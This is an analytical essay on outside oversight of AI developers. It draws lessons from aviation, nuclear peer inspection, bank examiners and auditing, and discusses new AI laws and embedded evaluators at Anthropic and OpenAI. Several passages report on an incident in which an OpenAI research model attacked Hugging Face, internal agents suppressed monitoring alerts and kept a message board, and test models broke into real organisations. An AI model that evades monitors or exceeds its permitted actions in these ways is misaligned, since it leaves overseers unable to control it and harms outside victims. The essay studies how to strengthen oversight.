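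The regulator also lacked information about the flight-control software that later caused both crashes. Boeing first described the software as able to move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The FAA agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

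In December 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA calculated that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. China grounded the aircraft the next day, Europe a day later, and the United States the day after that.

Delegation can work. American regulators had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. Its success depends on the regulator knowing enough to review the most dangerous items itself, and on delegates being able to report problems without risking their careers. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing appoints to these jobs and prohibited managers from interfering with them.

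### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979 because they feared that another accident like Three Mile Island would destroy their industry. About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people, some of them from rival companies, spends two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives hear one another's grades at an annual meeting, and a bad grade raises the plant's insurance premium. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes the arrangement.

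INPO's president, James Ellis, gave the results to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. In the early 1980s a typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year and produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output. By 2010 the typical plant had none and produced more than 91 per cent. Ellis was not a neutral witness. The federal regulator also tightened its own rules over the same years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the inspections.

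INPO also needed the regulator's backing. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, and the top executives left. Neither INPO nor the commission noticed in time that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. By 2002 the only thing holding back the coolant in one spot was a steel lining about a centimetre thick.

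Peer inspection suited electricity companies because they served separate regions and lost nothing by sharing good ideas. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a customer who loses trust in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day. One developer's accident might therefore help its rivals, unless governments respond by shutting down the whole industry.

### Near misses in the air

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

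The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA runs the system because pilots would not confide in the agency that could take away their licences. The system's staff remove names, look for patterns and send out warnings. They have received more than two million reports.

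When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It is separate from the FAA and can't write rules, so it has no past decisions of its own to defend and often criticises the FAA. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, cockpit warnings and training also helped produce this record, and investigators' findings prompted many of those improvements.

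That run ended when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come uncomfortably close there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, including 85 times when they were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had this data, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

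### What governments can demand of AI developers

AI developers now face a mixture of laws and promises.

| Measure | Date | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
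| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, and $3 million for later violations |
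| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | None; companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

Congress has passed no comparable law, which is why states such as California, New York and Illinois have written AI legislation of their own.

On paper the European powers resemble those of an aviation regulator, but the Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California's law covers some risks from internal use, but it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. An incident in which a model deceives its developer's monitors can qualify without an injury if the deception shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, but a company's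 lawyers could still be disputing whether it does when the 15-day reporting deadline passes.

Even so, on 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than the AI industry. Bonta blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, and calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found.

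California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The more serious demands are that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). A lawsuit is a late form of oversight, but it can compel a company to hand over records, which might include the responders' unpublished notes from 27 June.

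### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could see a model during training, before most regulators would hear of it.

The first arrangement did not look very independent. On 18 September Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm would evaluate its models, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or report, and no settled way to pay them. On the same day more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition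 is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture seems to fail that condition, because in December 2025 it had announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to its corporate clients.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones.

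Ten days later Anthropic gave computers, office space and access to internal tools to six people from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

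METR has already disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of letting AI automate AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

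Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic had promised stronger security and closer monitoring by the time AI had sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, and its own best estimate for October was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its sale of shares that it has crossed that threshold and is still evaluating the implications. METR may not have caused that admission, but investors and the public had an outside estimate to compare it with.

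Readers can't check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The assessment appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work, about the same as the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and its successor.

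OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there looking for signs that models try to undermine the people controlling them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that begins in early December:

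- Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing.
- OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce can report what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

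Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. The rule about internal models is the most worrying of these terms, because it would have kept the public from reading about the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The board committee would have read about it and had to decide what to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the scheme falls short of what Altman promised in September.

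Evaluators also learn from talking with staff, which may have become harder. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed their description of the company. Whichever account is right, some of their former colleagues may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

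Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers but don't always use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. METR can publish a finding, but it can't order Anthropic to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

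### Four levels of assurance

Some of these evaluators had already helped write a plan for more demanding oversight. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define such auditing as outsiders rigorously checking a developer's safety and security claims, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including the models it uses only internally, how it protects its data and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who tested only the sandbox would not have learned that OpenAI had run the ExploitGym tests without its monitors.

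Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly speak about particular systems. At level 2, they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At levels 3 and 4, they take progressively less on trust. A level 4 auditor could rule out having been deceived by the company about anything important, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and says the leading companies should move to level 2 soon.

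METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to level 2, but most of the best evidence was removed from the published version, so its readers get less assurance than METR did.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with all four companies taking part. The assessment period ended on 16 March, but OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' message board in late May. Even an accurate report from March could not have covered habits the models learned later, so the proposal combines occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and a fresh review after any serious incident.

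Staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would get some of the work, helped write the paper, but it also proposes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on one that Congress created for accounting in 2002. But in its 2023 inspections, more than twenty years after that reform, the accounting body found that 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. It deliberately picks risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

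### Reporting and analysing incidents

A developer's staff may know about a problem months before an auditor arrives. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University proposed combining mandatory reports of serious incidents with voluntary reports and complaints from the public. Mandatory reports make it harder to hide a disaster, while voluntary ones reveal near misses that no law has defined.

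Investigators also need evidence that is missing from public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news stories. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. Some lie in the system, such as the data its developers used in training. Some lie in the context, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Others are cognitive, such as a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's logs, documents about the model and details of the tools it could use, so the paper recommends that companies keep this material and provide it on request.

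If OpenAI had sent other developers a confidential report of the message board on 27 June, Anthropic might have searched its own records a month earlier than it did. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real organisations during tests since April. No law clearly required OpenAI to send such a report, because nothing had yet gone wrong outside OpenAI.

The California lawsuit has given OpenAI another reason to keep quiet. The Associated Press notes that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Punishing negligence is a proper aim, but a lawyer who reads that complaint may well advise the next developer to publish less. Aviation eased this conflict by having people report their own honest mistakes to NASA, while the FAA could still punish recklessness and courts could still hear claims after a crash. AI has no equivalent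 body for such reports. Creating one would mean protecting engineers from their employers as well as from the state, since an engineer who reports a dismissed alert also exposes company secrets.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, warned that an audit can reassure everyone even though nobody has checked whether the audited activity is safe. Auditors often can't examine an activity directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing policies, committees and signed forms, because auditors can see these.

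An auditor of this kind could have rated OpenAI well for 27 June, because its staff investigated an alert and explained it correctly. The only problem was that the test continued. A better auditor would stage an unannounced escape and measure how long people took to stop it.

Power's criticism applies most strongly where companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year. There is unusually good evidence that changing this arrangement helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. At a random selection of factories,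 auditors were instead assigned by lot, paid from a common fund and subject to surprise checks. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their factories cut their emissions.

This is a good reason to pay AI evaluators from a common fund. Refusing payment, as Transluce has done, avoids the worst conflict of interest, but an evaluator that relies on donations will struggle to keep up with the world's richest technology companies. The experiment is less helpful on measurement, because an inspector can put a probe in a chimney, but no similar instrument exists for a model's willingness to deceive.

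A more radical criticism is that regulation can reduce control. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) describes four ways this can happen. Organisations respond to new rules by adding committees and compliance officers until nobody has clear authority to act. Some of the new bodies exist mainly for show. Organisations also come to rely on outside suppliers whose systems they can't inspect, while remaining responsible for the results. The fourth is paralysis, in which people who could intervene no longer do.

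Nobody has shown that regulation causes this loss of control. Frimpong calls the paper conceptual, doesn't test the claim, and offers its propositions as a guide to research. The examples are mostly banks, hospitals and public bodies that buy AI, not the companies that build it. OpenAI's confusion in the summer also resembles the first mechanism, because different people knew different parts of the story, but outside regulation was still light then. A researcher could test the idea by timing how long companies take to stop a faulty system before and after a new law, and comparing them with similar companies that the law doesn't cover. Until somebody does, the idea is a sensible reminder to ask whether any new committee can switch a system off.

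### Whether rivalry defeats regulation

Many people doubt that outside oversight can survive competition between companies, or between the United States and China. Suppose a developer is four weeks ahead of its rival and an outside review takes six weeks. If it alone accepts the review, it falls two weeks behind. If a law imposes the same review on both, it keeps its lead. A common rule therefore solves the problem among the companies it binds, but gives an advantage to any company it doesn't cover. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", as CNBC reports, and has shown little interest in imposing such a rule.

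Competition has already weakened oversight but has not defeated it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because competitors might not pause, and it removed METR's best evidence so that competitors could not use it. In 2011, after Airbus threatened to win over American Airlines, one of Boeing's most loyal customers, Boeing chose to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. But airlines and manufacturers have competed fiercely for decades under rules strict enough to make flying very safe. Passengers wanted safe aircraft, and manufacturers could not sell an aircraft without a certificate.

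Competition between states can even help. If the world had relied on the FAA alone, the 737 MAX would have flown for longer after the second crash. California can sue OpenAI even if the White House objects, and a developer that wants European customers has to satisfy the European Commission. These authorities have power over a company because the company wants something from them. China and Europe could ground the 737 MAX because airlines needed their permission to fly it in their airspace, but a foreign company needs no such permission to run a model only for its own researchers.
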